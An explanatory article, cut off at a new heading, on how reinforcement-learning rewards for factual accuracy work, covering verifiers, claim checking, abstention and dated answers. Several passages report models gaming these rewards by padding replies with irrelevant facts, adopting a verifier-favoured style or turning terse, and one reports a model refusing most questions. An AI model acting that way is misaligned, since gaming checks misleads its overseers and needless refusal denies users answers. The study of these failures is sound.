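# Rewarding factual accuracy when facts are contested, outdated or still changing

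## How models are rewarded for accuracy, and when no single answer is right

A factuality reward is a score used in training a language model that measures how true the model's answer appears to be. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, which makes them fluent but not reliable. Developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a checker scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

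This works well for a question with one fixed answer, such as a sum or the capital of Australia. For many other questions people ask, the answer may have changed since somebody wrote it down, scientists may still be arguing about it, or it may depend partly on facts and partly on what a society ought to want. Researchers disagree about what a developer should reward in those cases.

The problem matters more as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, had higher rates of false statements in long answers than comparable models without that training, by an average of 10 and 13 percentage points respectively. The researchers guess that reasoning training has mostly rewarded mathematics and code and has neglected factual accuracy.

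### The training loop

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, describe the standard procedure. The model writes several answers to the same question. A verifier, meaning the program or second model that checks answers, compares each one with a reference answer, the stored answer that the verifier treats as correct. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The training algorithm then works out how each answer did relative to the rest of its group:

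$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the "advantage" of answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" eight times and answers "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" twice. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each "Canberra" gets an advantage of +0.58 and each "Sydney" gets −1.73. Over many thousands of questions, the model's answers shift towards whatever the verifier accepts. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

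That formula accounts for truth only through the verifier. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

### Two ways to check an answer

The simpler check compares the model's answer with a reference answer. *SpeCal* (2026) describes the most basic version, the binary correctness reward, in which the final answer is extracted from the model's text and scores 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 if it does not. For multiple-choice questions, the comparison can be crude. In one set of experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the verifier used text patterns to pick out the option letter.

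A checker can misjudge an answer even when the reference answer is correct. One that compares characters may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". In the results that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer in mathematics, but they recognised only 86 to 93% of the right ones. On general science questions, they recognised only 35 to 58% of right answers. Language models used as verifiers handle varied wording better but can accept wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a model-based verifier produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted), while a rule-based checker produced none.

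Researchers can't grade a reply of several paragraphs by comparing it with a stored answer, so they split it into separate claims and check each one against documents. For example, a language model breaks the reply "India is the most populous country, with about 1.48 billion people, and it passed China in 2015" into three claims. A search engine or database, called the source collection, supplies documents relevant to each claim, and a language model judges whether they support it. The first two claims would pass and the 2015 date would fail, so the reply has a factual precision of two thirds.

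Chen and colleagues cut the time for a check of this kind from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, then used it to train a model. They found that a model rewarded only for precision can exploit the check by giving short answers, because one safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones. Adding credit for detail let the model earn credit for irrelevant facts. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, it called him an immigration attorney, said that specific details were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The team therefore rewarded relevance as well.

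### Four reasons for doubt

The Wildes reply illustrates the simplest reason for doubt, which is that the model lacks the facts. A biographer could supply them, but the model did not acquire them in training. The sensible reply is either an abstention, which means declining to answer (for example, "I don't know"), or a hedge, which is wording that signals less than full confidence. In the other three cases, even a perfectly informed person would have something to explain.

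"China is the most populous country" is an expired claim, one that was once true but no longer is. In *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country*, a United Nations policy brief, Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth (2023) put the crossover in April 2023, at 1,425,775,850 people. They warned that the date was approximate, partly because India had not held a census since 2011. The gap has since grown so large that this uncertainty no longer affects which country is larger. BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) gives China's official population as 1.405 billion at the end of 2025, down 3.4 million in a year. In November 2026 the UN Population Fund estimated India's at 1.4766 billion, according to *దేశంలోని మొత్తం జనాభా 147.66 కోట్లు* (2026), a report in the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy.

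Some stored answers are out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that SelfAware, a set of test questions released in May 2023, still gave China as the most populous country. By the UN's estimate, that answer was already outdated when the test came out, probably because SelfAware drew on older collections of questions. Live search can also turn up outdated answers. *World Population Data by Country and Continent Rank* (Langtree, 2017), a web page with an update date of August 30, 2026, still has India on course to take first place "by 2028". Even the UN brief is outdated on one point. It put India's next census in 2024, but the count began on April 1, 2026, according to News On AIR's *World's largest and first digitallly conducted India's Census-2027 begins today* (2026).

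The evidence has not settled whether moderate drinking protects the heart. This is a contested claim, meaning one on which informed people or reliable sources currently disagree. The older view was that it probably does. The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) quotes an earlier US dietary advisory report that cited "strong evidence from observational studies" for a link between moderate drinking and lower cardiovascular risk. Such studies compare people who chose to drink with people who chose not to, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

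Newer work has weakened the case that drinking can protect health. The American College of Cardiology's *Uncorking the Evidence* (2026) cites analyses that pool data on individual participants, and Mendelian randomisation, which compares people who by chance inherited different gene variants that affect drinking. Neither shows a clinically significant benefit. The review recommends abstinence but says the field still needs large randomised trials. The Alcohol Intake and Health Study, which the Biden administration had commissioned, came out in June 2026. It found "no protective effect" even at low levels, according to co-author Katherine Keyes, quoted by the Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health. The study estimates that alcohol directly causes premature death in 1 in 1,000 people who have one drink a day and 1 in 25 who have two (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

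There is also evidence on the other side. The American College of Cardiology's *The Health Impacts of Alcohol Depend on What You Drink* (2026) announced a study of more than 340,000 British adults. According to Epocrates, moderate wine drinkers had a 21% lower risk of dying from cardiovascular disease than people who never or only occasionally drank, while even a low intake of spirits, beer or cider was associated with a 9% higher risk. Harvard Health Publishing's *Alcohol and heart health* still calls the cardiovascular effects of light to moderate drinking uncertain.

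The wine result is observational, so it has the same weakness as the older studies, and on balance the evidence has moved against protection. A flat "yes" is now poorly supported, and although a flat "no" is closer, it doesn't mention the lack of trials. It also doesn't separate the claim that drinking does not protect the heart from the claim that drinking shortens life, and a verifier could easily confuse the two.

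Official guidance would not have settled this question for a verifier. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration decided not to feature the Alcohol Intake and Health Study in its new dietary guidelines, amid pushback from the alcohol industry and a congressional committee. A source collection limited to those guidelines would omit the study for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

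A dispute can also mix facts with values, as with the claim that voter ID laws lower turnout. Some US states require voters to show identification at the polls, often with a photo. Republican politicians mostly support these laws, and Democratic politicians mostly oppose them. Researchers can test part of the claim by comparing the change in turnout after a law takes effect with the change in states without one. Such studies have not all agreed, and the claim is vague enough to allow different findings. The laws range from strict photo requirements to rules that accept a utility bill, and total turnout can hold steady while one group's falls.

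Two people could accept the same figure for the law's effect on turnout, say a fall of half a percentage point, and still disagree about the law because one gives more weight to preventing fraud and the other to keeping voting easy. Users often ask about the turnout figure, though the underlying disagreement is often about how much each goal matters. An answer can give the correct figure and still favor one side through the information it includes alongside it.

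### Why one score cannot tell them apart

Suppose a model answers the population question eight times, six times with India and twice with China, and the stored answer is China. Each "China" gets +1.73 and each "India" gets −0.58, the reverse of the Canberra example. Training pushes the model away from India, the correct answer, and the reward record is the same as if the model had made six ordinary mistakes.

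Now suppose the model is asked something it doesn't know, such as the birth year of a minor painter. Four of its eight replies are "I don't know", three give a wrong year and one gives the right year by luck. The lucky guess gets +2.65, and the other seven replies get −0.38 each, whether they abstained or guessed wrong. If the lucky guess had also been wrong, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the model would not have changed. Under this scheme, an abstention never gets a positive reward, and it gets a negative one whenever another reply is right.

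A verifier that extracts the final answer ignores any hedging around it, so "probably India" and "India, without any question" get the same score. Splitting a long answer into claims does not help much with abstention, at least in Chen and colleagues' version. A reply that only abstains contains no supported claims, so it gets no credit for precision or detail, the same as a reply made up entirely of false claims.

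On alcohol, a careful reply might be that older studies suggested a benefit, newer ones mostly do not, and nobody has run the decisive trial. If the stored answer is "no", a strict verifier gives this reply 0. A lenient one may give it 1, the same score as a bare "no", so training would not favor the careful reply. With claim splitting, the verdict on "moderate drinking lowers the risk of heart disease" may depend on which documents the search returns. For the voter ID question, a one-word reference answer could at most cover the half about turnout.

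A reward of 0 therefore has at least four possible causes, each requiring a different correction. The model may need to abstain, check the date, describe the dispute, or separate the measurement from the judgement. The reward doesn't show which correction is needed, so training treats every case the same way.

In mathematics, a large training set can partly offset such errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the rewards on 40% of the questions were reversed. The model's score on a standard mathematics test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct, though another model's performance collapsed when only 30% were reversed. This tolerance probably does not carry over to facts. The same method can solve thousands of equations, so correctly rewarded questions can make up for a faulty one, but few other questions in a training set would teach a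 model that India has passed China in population.

### Five views of what to reward

Researchers and developers have gone in five directions.

1. Reward only answers that a verifier can check against a fixed reference, and keep other questions out of accuracy training.
2. Reward answers that are true at a stated date, so that "China" is right for 2015 and wrong for 2026.
3. Reward confidence that matches the chance of being right, so that a model does best by attaching 60% to the kind of answer that proves correct 60% of the time.
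4. Reward accurate reports of disagreement among sources and scientists, including which side has the better evidence.
5. Reward even-handedness on political questions, so that people on opposing sides could each accept the answer as fair.

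## Reward only answers that can be checked against a fixed reference

The most cautious approach is to reward accuracy only on questions whose answers are undisputed and will not change. In the population example, training pushed the model away from "India" because the stored answer was out of date. A developer who uses only questions with permanent answers prevents most mistakes of that kind before training starts. Short fixed answers also leave a model little to exploit, since padding a response that says "Sydney" won't make it match "Canberra". Developers also hope that a model that learns to separate knowledge from guesswork on settled questions will keep doing so on ungraded ones.

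### A rule for choosing questions

OpenAI set such a rule for SimpleQA, a test made up of 4,326 short factual questions. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), every question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so they had to ask which city or which company. A question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season, because the answer might change in the next one. Writers also could not simply add "as of 2023" to a question, which the team thought would make the set contrived. Although SimpleQA is a test, a developer could choose training questions in the same way.

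A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if the second person thought the answer was disputable or likely to change. A third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the team estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set was faulty. In one case, history.com and Wikipedia gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

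Later tests mostly kept the rule. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) lists "static" among its five main features. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) accepts questions whose answers are static or specific to a stated time, and requires Wikipedia to support each answer. *Thomson* (August 2026), a report on a new model, still uses a cleaned version of SimpleQA and describes its questions as having "single indisputable answers".

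That cleaned version is Google's *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which cut the set to 1,000 questions. When 1,218 questions were left, the team dropped 145 of them (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That is well above OpenAI's 3%, although earlier filtering had favored questions that leading models got wrong, which probably raised the share of faulty ones. Still, the people assigned to exclude disputed questions missed some. A reward built on such questions would be much cleaner than one built on arbitrary questions, but it would still punish some correct answers.

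### Closing off shortcuts

For long replies, researchers usually stop using a stored answer but still assume that a verifier can sort claims into right and wrong. However, a longer reply gives the model more ways to earn reward without being useful.

Chen and colleagues at Meta, whose early model padded its reply about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law, settled on this reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(y_{\text{ans}} \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

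$T$ is the number of factual claims in the reply and $F$ is the number that search results support. The fraction $F/(T+1)$ is roughly the factual precision, and it discourages false claims. Adding 1 to $T$ avoids dividing by zero when a reply contains no claims. It also reduces the reward for stating a single safe fact, so one correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while fifty out of fifty score 0.98.

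The logarithm rewards detail, which keeps the model from retreating into short replies. It grows more and more slowly, so the fiftieth fact adds much less than the fifth. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the reply better than a reference response, which is the original model's attempt at the question. The reference response need not be correct, because it only sets a standard of quality. This last term stops the model from padding its replies with irrelevant material. A reply in the wrong format gets −1 whatever it contains.

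The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with different parts of the reward switched on. The results are averages over six sets of questions, and GPT-4o judged which replies were better.

| Parts of the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per reply | Preferred to the original model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
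| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main result is a fall of 23.1 percentage points in the hallucination rate, defined here as the share of claims that the search results do not support. It comes from a run that rewarded only precision and relevance, without the detail term. In this comparison, the model trained on precision alone did not start giving short replies. Its problem was relevance, and adding the detail term made that worse.

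An older method, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies collected beforehand, was almost as accurate. It cut the hallucination rate by 22.8 points, but GPT-4o preferred its replies to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. So the main benefit of the Meta design was that it reduced errors without making the replies less helpful. No human checked the results. The team cites an estimate of $4 per reply for human checking and warns that the model may have been fitted to the quirks of the automatic checker used in training.

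A second group, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, made the reward simpler. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a reply a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. They call this Binary RAR, for "retrieval-augmented reward". A biography with one wrong date gets 0, even if the rest is excellent. The verifier checks the entire reply at once against eight passages from the documents, and does not penalize claims that the passages do not mention.

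They reason that models exploit partial credit. When they had the verifier rate replies from 0 to 10 instead, the model learned to write in the style the verifier favored. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model wrote true but less relevant claims.

An all-or-nothing reward has its own obvious shortcut, which is to say very little. Binary RAR relies on a penalty to prevent this. Training maximises

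$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward for reply $y$ to question $x$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have drifted from the original model's. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. In one experiment with $\beta$ at 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative replies. Raising it to 0.003 stopped this.

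For Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, Binary RAR cut the hallucination rate on requests for biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. The average rate across this test and a second test of long replies fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On two tests with short answers, the average share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly cut false statements.

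The group also trained the same model with a reward based on VeriScore, the claim-by-claim check that the Meta team uses, apparently without Meta's relevance term. That lowered the long-reply average to 40.6%, almost as far as Binary RAR did, but the model's score on a general helpfulness test dropped from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under Binary RAR. Some of Binary RAR's stability came from the researchers' rule of stopping training if any general ability test fell by more than 10%.

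### How the model learned to abstain

Most of the improvement on short questions came from abstention. An answer of "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer, without a special reward for abstaining.

In the earlier example of eight replies about the minor painter, a binary correctness reward favored only the lucky guess. Under Binary RAR, if a document gives the right year, the four abstentions and the lucky guess each get an advantage of +0.77, and the three wrong years each get −1.29. If no document gives the year, all eight replies earn 1 and the model learns nothing from them.

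This works only because Qwen3-8B already answered "I don't know" occasionally, so training could reinforce that response. Abstaining on every question would earn a perfect reward, but the drift penalty keeps the model from doing so. Where the original model reliably answered correctly, switching to "I don't know" would earn no extra reward and would increase the drift penalty.

The effect appears on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. Out of every 100 questions, the original model got about 20 right and 71 wrong. After training, it got 18 right and 27 wrong, and abstained on 55. When the researchers told it to guess regardless, it scored 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its ability to answer correctly. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the trained model abstained on 27.5% of questions, and its accuracy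 on the questions it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

### Cheaper checks

Running a large verifier on every reply is slow, and two other designs avoid it. One is CorVer, from *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which uses word counts. A small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and an index counts how often those words occur near each other in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A sentence scores −0.2 for a count of zero and +0.1 for a count of 20 or more, with steps in between. CorVer also compares the final answer with a stored reference answer. A match adds 2 to the reward, and anything else, including "I don't know", subtracts 1.

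The counts give some indication of whether a sentence is true. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. They then trained six models and tested each on five sets of questions, and accuracy rose in all 30 cases. The average gain ranged from 9.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, to 2.3 points on SimpleQA, where the models' initial accuracy was between 2% and 6%. For two of the models, training took under two hours on average, compared with 10 to 19 hours for four rival methods.

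The counts also make it easy for false claims to earn a reward. CorVer discards the relation between subject and object, so "India overtook China" and "China overtook India" lead to the same search and the same reward. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that the Philadelphia Flyers had beaten the Buffalo Sabres in the 1975 Stanley Cup final by winning game 5 on May 19. The Flyers actually won the final in game 6, on May 27. The sentence still earned +0.1 because the extractor had picked out only the two teams.

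The stored answers partly offset this weakness. For one model, accuracy on a trivia test was 66.2% with the full reward, 59.0% without the stored answers and 59.6% without the counts.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a method called KLCF that does the computationally heavy checking before training begins. The original model answers each question eight times, and the answers are split into claims and checked against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivial items, become a checklist for that question. During training, a reply gains reward for covering the checklist and loses it for contradicting an item. A small scoring model, trained on the same verified claims, estimates the truth of everything in the reply.

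Because the checklist contains only facts the model has already produced, the reward encourages it to state what it knows without inventing more. With Qwen2.5-14B, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On a separate test of long replies, coverage of relevant facts rose from 0.61 to 0.78, with no loss of precision. Both parts of the reward were necessary. Rewarding truthfulness alone resulted in 69.6% of claims in biographies being supported, but coverage on a Wikipedia-based test fell from 0.66 to 0.37.

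KLCF needs no searches during training. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a method that looks up each claim. Building the checklists and training the scoring models took 20 hours. Li and colleagues justify this one-time work by calling the result "permanently reusable".

### What each design freezes

A fixed reference stays accurate only if the facts in it don't change. "India has held no census since 2011" was true in July 2025, and a checklist from that month could reasonably include it. A new census began in April 2026. A model that mentioned it would now contradict the checklist and lose reward, even though its answer was up to date.

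The four designs differ in how vulnerable they are to this problem and in what they train a model to do when it has no answer.

| Design | What the verifier consults | What stays frozen | What "I don't know" earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward | Live Google Search | Only the questions | No credit for precision or detail |
| Binary RAR | Web pages saved before training | Up to ten pages per question | 1, the same as a correct answer |
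| CorVer | Word counts and reference answers | One copy of Wikipedia and the stored answers | −1, the same as a wrong answer |
| KLCF | A checklist and a scoring model | Claims checked against Wikipedia in July 2025 | No credit on the checklist |

A frozen source makes rewards fast to compute with few resources, and it gives the same reply the same evidence each time. With live search, a claim that passes one week could fail the next because the search engine has reordered its results. But the reward can only be as current as the frozen copy. Li and colleagues list their static source as a limitation and suggest adding live retrieval.

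Another weakness of Binary RAR's saved pages is that they depend partly on what an older model answered. The researchers took their questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and found pages for each question by searching for the text of the chatbot's logged reply. If that reply was out of date, the search may well have favored pages that were out of date in the same way.

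None of the four designs tests whether an answer will stay true, as SimpleQA does. They select questions that a program can check, which is a looser standard. GPT-4.1 chose Binary RAR's questions by looking for replies with verifiable factual content, and a reply about alcohol and heart disease contains plenty of it. A developer who wanted to reward only settled questions would need to add one filter for dispute and another for change, and SimpleQA suggests that even careful human filters miss some cases. How much the frozen copies matter depends on how fast facts expire, which a later section covers.

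### The questions left out

A developer can leave the alcohol question out of training, but users will still ask it. The main objection to this approach is that the model will then answer from habits that accuracy training has done nothing to improve. The training may also have focused on the questions where users need it least. Haas and colleagues found that models scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified once they could use search tools, so models with search can already answer most questions about obscure but settled facts.

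Leaving a question out of training doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior on it stays the same, because training changes parameters that the model uses for every question. The drift penalty limits the change, but training computes it only on the questions in the training set. Binary RAR barely changed the average score on ten general tests (62.2, against 61.6 before), which is reassuring about mathematics, code and following instructions, but those tests don't cover disputed topics.

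Defenders can reply that caution learned on settled questions may transfer to unsettled ones. Binary RAR provides some support for this. Its model was trained on requests people had typed to a chatbot, and it then abstained selectively on trivia and graduate-level science. The tests told it to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, but the model before this training had the same instruction and rarely followed it.

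Other results are less encouraging. Fan and colleagues also trained models with KnowRL, an earlier method whose reward gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. After 200 training steps, Qwen3-4B refused 26,868 of 40,964 test questions. Accuracy on attempted questions is more informative than the number of refusals, because a model can refuse this often and still choose well which questions to answer. Fan and colleagues report that in the original KnowRL study, refusals on SimpleQA rose from 21% to 38%, but accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 2.97% to 3.21%. That model learned to refuse more often but got little better at choosing when to refuse, although it knew so few of the answers that refusing almost any question would have been right.

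It is also unclear how well accuracy transfers from short answers to long ones, a question Wei and colleagues left open when they released SimpleQA. Training with Binary RAR on open-ended requests improved short answers, which suggests transfer in the other direction. CorVer offers a little evidence of transfer from short to long. After training on short questions, one model's written reasoning contained slightly more supported facts per response (1.44 instead of 1.29), and the share of facts that were supported rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. But these responses averaged fewer than two facts each, far fewer than a multi-paragraph answer would contain.

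All of these tests use questions with settled answers, so they cannot show how models handle contested or changing facts. Abstention may also be the wrong habit to transfer. It suits a model that lacks the facts, but a model asked about moderate drinking may know the studies well. Learned caution would not help much with outdated claims either. If a model learned from thousands of once-correct documents that China is the most populous country, it has little reason to be unsure.

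## Reward answers that are true at a stated date

Many facts that change are settled once they are tied to a date. "China is the most populous country" became false in 2023, but "China was the most populous country in 2015" will stay true. On this view, a developer can keep questions with changing answers in accuracy training by storing dates with each answer and rewarding whichever answer was true on the stated date.

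The main tool is the validity interval, the period during which a claim is true. Adding it turns the outdated claim "Barack Obama is president of the United States" into "Barack Obama was president of the United States from January 20, 2009 to January 20, 2017", which does not go out of date. In general, "X holds office" becomes "X held office from $t_1$ to $t_2$", with $t_2$ left blank if X is still in office.

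Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, give a precise version. A fact $\phi$ pairs an entity with a relation, such as "United States" with "head of government". Its history is a list of entries

$$(h_i,\; t_{\text{start}}^{(i)},\; t_{\text{end}}^{(i)})$$

where $h_i$ is the person or organization that held the position during interval $i$. Each interval includes its start date and excludes its end date, so two holders never share the day of a handover. The reference answer is then no longer a single name. It is a function $a^*(\phi, t)$ that returns the right name for any date $t$.

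A grader can use such a history to tell an outdated answer from an invented one. Suppose a team had coach A until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C since then. If asked in 2026 who coaches the team, a model trained on text up to 2022 might name B, who was the coach when its training data ended, or D, who never coached the team. A binary correctness reward gives both answers 0.

Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty can be used to identify its outdated facts. Across six models, existing methods based on uncertainty, consistency or correctness scored between 0.49 and 0.56 at picking out facts that had changed since training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations scored between 0.80 and 0.93. This supports the earlier doubt about whether learned caution helps with expired claims, although the models do contain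 some information about which facts are likely to have changed.

### From dated text to dated questions

Researchers first put dates into the training text, to which Dhingra and colleagues added timestamps in 2022. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) credits them with showing that a model can hold different knowledge for different times. They also built TempLAMA, a set of about 50,000 fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers depend on the year.

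In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six small models, each on web pages collected in a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. A question about 2016 uses only the models trained on pages from 2016 or earlier, so the answer cannot draw on later facts. Splitting the training data this way reduced general ability. The combined system averaged 49.6% on eight general tests, against 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text.

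Other researchers wrote tests whose answers can change. RealTime QA drew new questions from the news every week. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* that its updates have stopped because of the cost of writing questions by hand. FreshQA has 600 hand-written questions, grouped by whether their answers change fast, slowly or never. Faro and colleagues note that GPT-4, a model from 2023, got only 14% of the fast-changing ones right. A newer test, *StaleBench* (2026), measures whether an AI agent that has saved both the old and the new value of a fact retrieves the current one.

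To train on such questions, a developer would need far more of them than people can write and update by hand. The developer would also need to know how soon each answer is likely to change, more precisely than "fast" or "slowly." Two recent projects meet these needs.

### Right answers with wrong dates

Kim and colleagues generate the questions in their test, TDBench, from a temporal database, a table in which each row has a start date and an end date. When somebody adds a new president to the table, a program can then produce the new questions and answers automatically.

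The program first looks for columns that together determine a single answer at any given time. For example, country and role determine the name of a president, because a country has one president at a time, but that name changes over the years. The program then adds a time condition, using 13 possible relations between two periods, such as one ending before the other starts. Finally, a language model turns the query into a question.

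One query searches a table of leaders for a president of Brazil whose term ended four months before May 1, 2019. It finds Michel Temer, whose term ended on January 1, 2019. The language model GPT-4o might word this query as "Which Brazilian president left office exactly four months before May 1, 2019?" The database supplies both the answer and the date needed to reach it. A reply that names Temer but gives 2018 as the end of his term gets credit for the answer but not for the date.

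Kim and colleagues asked eight models from 2022 to 2024 about current facts. On questions built from Wikipedia data, the models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but the right answer with the right dates only 35.2% of the time. On same-sex marriage laws, the figures were 83.5% and 40.7%. The model that judged the dates agreed with a manual check about 91% of the time, so its mistakes can't explain most of the gap. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors.

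A model that has the wrong start date for a law will probably apply the law to years when it was not in force. Rewarding only the current answer never corrects this, because that answer can be right even when the start date is wrong.

The database can also produce questions that have no answer. No US president left office exactly half a year before January 20, 2001, but one model answered "Bill Clinton", whose term ended on January 20 itself. GPT-4o handled 62.4% of the no-answer questions correctly and Mixtral-8x7B only 7.8%. These questions would be useful in training because a model can't earn the reward by matching a name to a familiar date.

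### How soon an answer will change

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) presents RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions sorted into twelve classes by how soon the answer is expected to change. The classes range from "within an hour" to "never". The US president falls under "a few years", and the chemical symbol for gold under "never".

They also label each question as stationary or non-stationary. The answer to a stationary question always changes at about the same rate. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary, because its answer can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same until the next ones. About 28% of the questions are non-stationary.

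Language models produced these labels. Llama 3.3, an open model, classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became the label. Three other models voted on whether the question was stationary. If Llama's 13 answers varied, the researchers marked the question non-stationary even if the other models had voted that it was stationary. That rule is questionable, since the variation may have come only from Llama's uncertainty about the class. Six graduate students then labeled a sample of 240 questions. Their majority answer matched the models' class exactly for 76% of the questions, was within one class of it for 81%, and matched the stationarity label for 78%.

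Piryani and colleagues then asked six models to predict the class from the question alone. The most accurate, Gemma 3 with a few worked examples, predicted the exact class for 52% of questions and was within one class of the label for 79%. That would be accurate enough to tell hourly facts from yearly ones.

The models did much worse when circumstances changed the rate. For each non-stationary question, the researchers wrote two short contexts that called for different classes, such as the middle of the Olympics and the year after. Gemma was right in 47% of the first contexts and 45% of the second, but it got both right for only 14.8% of the questions, compared with about 21% if its successes in the two contexts had been unrelated. It apparently tended to give the same class in both contexts.

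### Training on dated answers

LegalSearch-R1, which Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, is probably the closest anyone has come to training a model with a dated reward. Chinese courts generally have to apply the law that was in force at the time of a case, so the right answer can depend on the year. For one set of facts, the 2009 version of an article on probation leads to the opposite conclusion from the 2023 version.

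The researchers stored every historical version of 16 major statutes and gave each article a validity interval. When the model searches this collection, it sees only articles that were in force on the relevant date. Training uses a binary reward for correctness, judged against the reference answer for that date. When the model must recite an article as it stood in a given year, its text has to overlap at least 95% with the original.

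After training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap on the recitation task, compared with 63.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that worked from memory. Much of that lead must come from the smaller model being able to look up the text. Both models were right 13.3% of the time when predicting prison terms.

LegalSearch-R1's searches are better evidence about the reward. The number that mentioned a date rose from about 100 to over 250 during training, although the reward depended only on the answer's format and correctness. So a reward for dated answers can teach a model to pay attention to dates. However, Fan, Zhou and colleagues also trained rival search agents on the same legal questions, and these made 97 to 227 dated searches in testing, compared with 502 for LegalSearch-R1. The dated questions alone evidently don't explain LegalSearch-R1's total. The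 statute collection and an extra training term that strengthened learning at uncertain planning steps probably contributed.

Other projects reward the use of dates more directly. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the answer also reinforces right answers drawn from the wrong period, so it adds separate rewards for noticing that a question depends on time, finding the right period and retrieving enough evidence. *Memory-T1* (2025) adds a reward for choosing conversations from the right dates.

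*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains models to ignore everything after a cutoff date, so that researchers can test predictions fairly on past events. The model lists its evidence with dates, and a verifier counts the items in each reply that come from after the cutoff ($n$). If any reply in a group contains such an item, each reply in the group earns $e^{-0.5n}$, which is 1 for a clean reply and 0.61 for one with a single late item. The model earns rewards for good predictions only when every reply in the group is clean. Training this way cut the share of late evidence from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

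None of these methods rechecks its stored answers on a schedule or rewards a reply for stating how recent its information is. No published method appears to combine those features with a dated reward. The following design combines parts that researchers have tested separately, but nobody has measured how well the whole design works.

### Building a dated reward

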